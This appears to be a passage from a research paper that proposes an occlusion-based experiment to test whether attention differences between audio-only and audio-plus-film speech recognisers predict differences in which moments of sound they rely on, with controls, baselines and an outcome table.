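All of these correlations compare words within one model. Foley and colleagues' conclusion about speech requires something else: that a difference in attention between two models predicts a difference in what they rely on. One could test this by covering the same moment of the sound in both of their recognisers. The evidence above suggests the following design:

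1. Train at least four copies of each recogniser with different random seeds. Give the audio model unrelated film, so that both kinds have the same size. During training, replace short random stretches of sound with noise, so that covered sound is familiar to both.
2. In a test recording, cover one time bin of the sound and leave the film unchanged. Do this in the recording itself, because the WavLM features at neighbouring moments would still contain some of the covered sound.
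3. Measure how much the log-probability of the transcript $y$ falls when bin $k$ is missing from the input $x$: $r_k = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x_{-k})$.
4. Subtract the audio model's loss from the multimodal model's: $\Delta_k = r_k^M - r_k^U$.
5. Compare the size of these differences with those between copies of the same kind of recogniser, resampling both whole clips and training runs.
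6. Check whether the difference in attention at a bin predicts $\Delta_k$.

The third step uses probabilities for individual clips because overall error rates can hide large differences between models. In *Mixed Signals*, Srikanth, Chen and Hirschberg (2025) trained models to detect empathy in recorded speech. The video model was 77% accurate and a model with video, audio and text was 76% accurate, but they gave different labels to 33% of the test clips. If their errors were completely unrelated, they would disagree on about 36%. Some of the disagreement may come from training alone, so the fifth step is necessary here.

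The subtraction only makes sense if both recognisers use the same transcript. The phonetician's transcript is available for every clip, but a model can rely on a sound and still transcribe it incorrectly. The analysis would therefore be worth repeating with the models' own transcripts, on clips where the two models' transcripts match.

The bins should be wider than those in the original study, which were a tenth of a phoneme each, because covering 10 milliseconds may have no measurable effect. Three bins per phoneme would be a reasonable start. Covering longer stretches would show whether neighbouring moments provide the same evidence, and repeating the tests with a second type of noise would show how much the results depend on the noise used.

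Suppose covering the start of an *a* lowers the audio model's score by 0.2 and the multimodal model's by 0.5, while covering the middle lowers them by 0.8 and 0.3. Adding the film has then shifted reliance towards the start. If the multimodal model's drops were 0.1 and 0.4 instead, it would rely less on the sound overall, but the start would account for a fifth of the total drop in both models. A comparison should therefore include both the size of the drops and their distribution over the phoneme.

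The attention check also needs a baseline. If differences in attention and in reliance both tend to be larger at the edges of phonemes, they will correlate even if neither predicts the other for any particular sound. The correlation should therefore be calculated only across examples of the same class of sound in the same bin. Copies of the same recogniser allow a further test. They also differ in attention, and if attention is informative, those differences should predict differences in reliance.

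The possible outcomes would mean:

| Attention differs by more than retraining | Reliance differs by more than retraining | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, as attention predicts | Film changes which moments of the sound the model relies on, and attention shows where |
| Yes | Yes, but attention doesn't predict it | Film changes reliance, but the attention plots point to the wrong moments |
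| Yes | No | Attention moves without a detectable change in reliance on the sound |
| No | Yes | Film changes reliance in a way that attention comparisons miss |
| No | No | There is no evidence that film changes how the model uses the sound |

If only attention differs, the model may have shifted its attention to use the film, since a single weight covers both signals. Covering the film alone at the same bin, and then the film and sound together, would test this. Along with the unaltered input and the run with only the sound covered, this gives four runs per bin, enough to calculate two-player Shapley values for each moment. If the multimodal model uses the early tongue movement in "a roll", covering the film at the start of the *a* should make the *r* less probable.

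Finding no difference would mean little unless the test can detect a known difference. Hasić and colleagues checked their method on classifiers trained to depend on only the image or only the text, and it identified the right modality every time. For speech, one could train a recogniser on recordings in which noise hides the first third of every vowel. The recogniser would have to rely on later moments, and the occlusion test should show this before anyone uses it to measure the effect of film.
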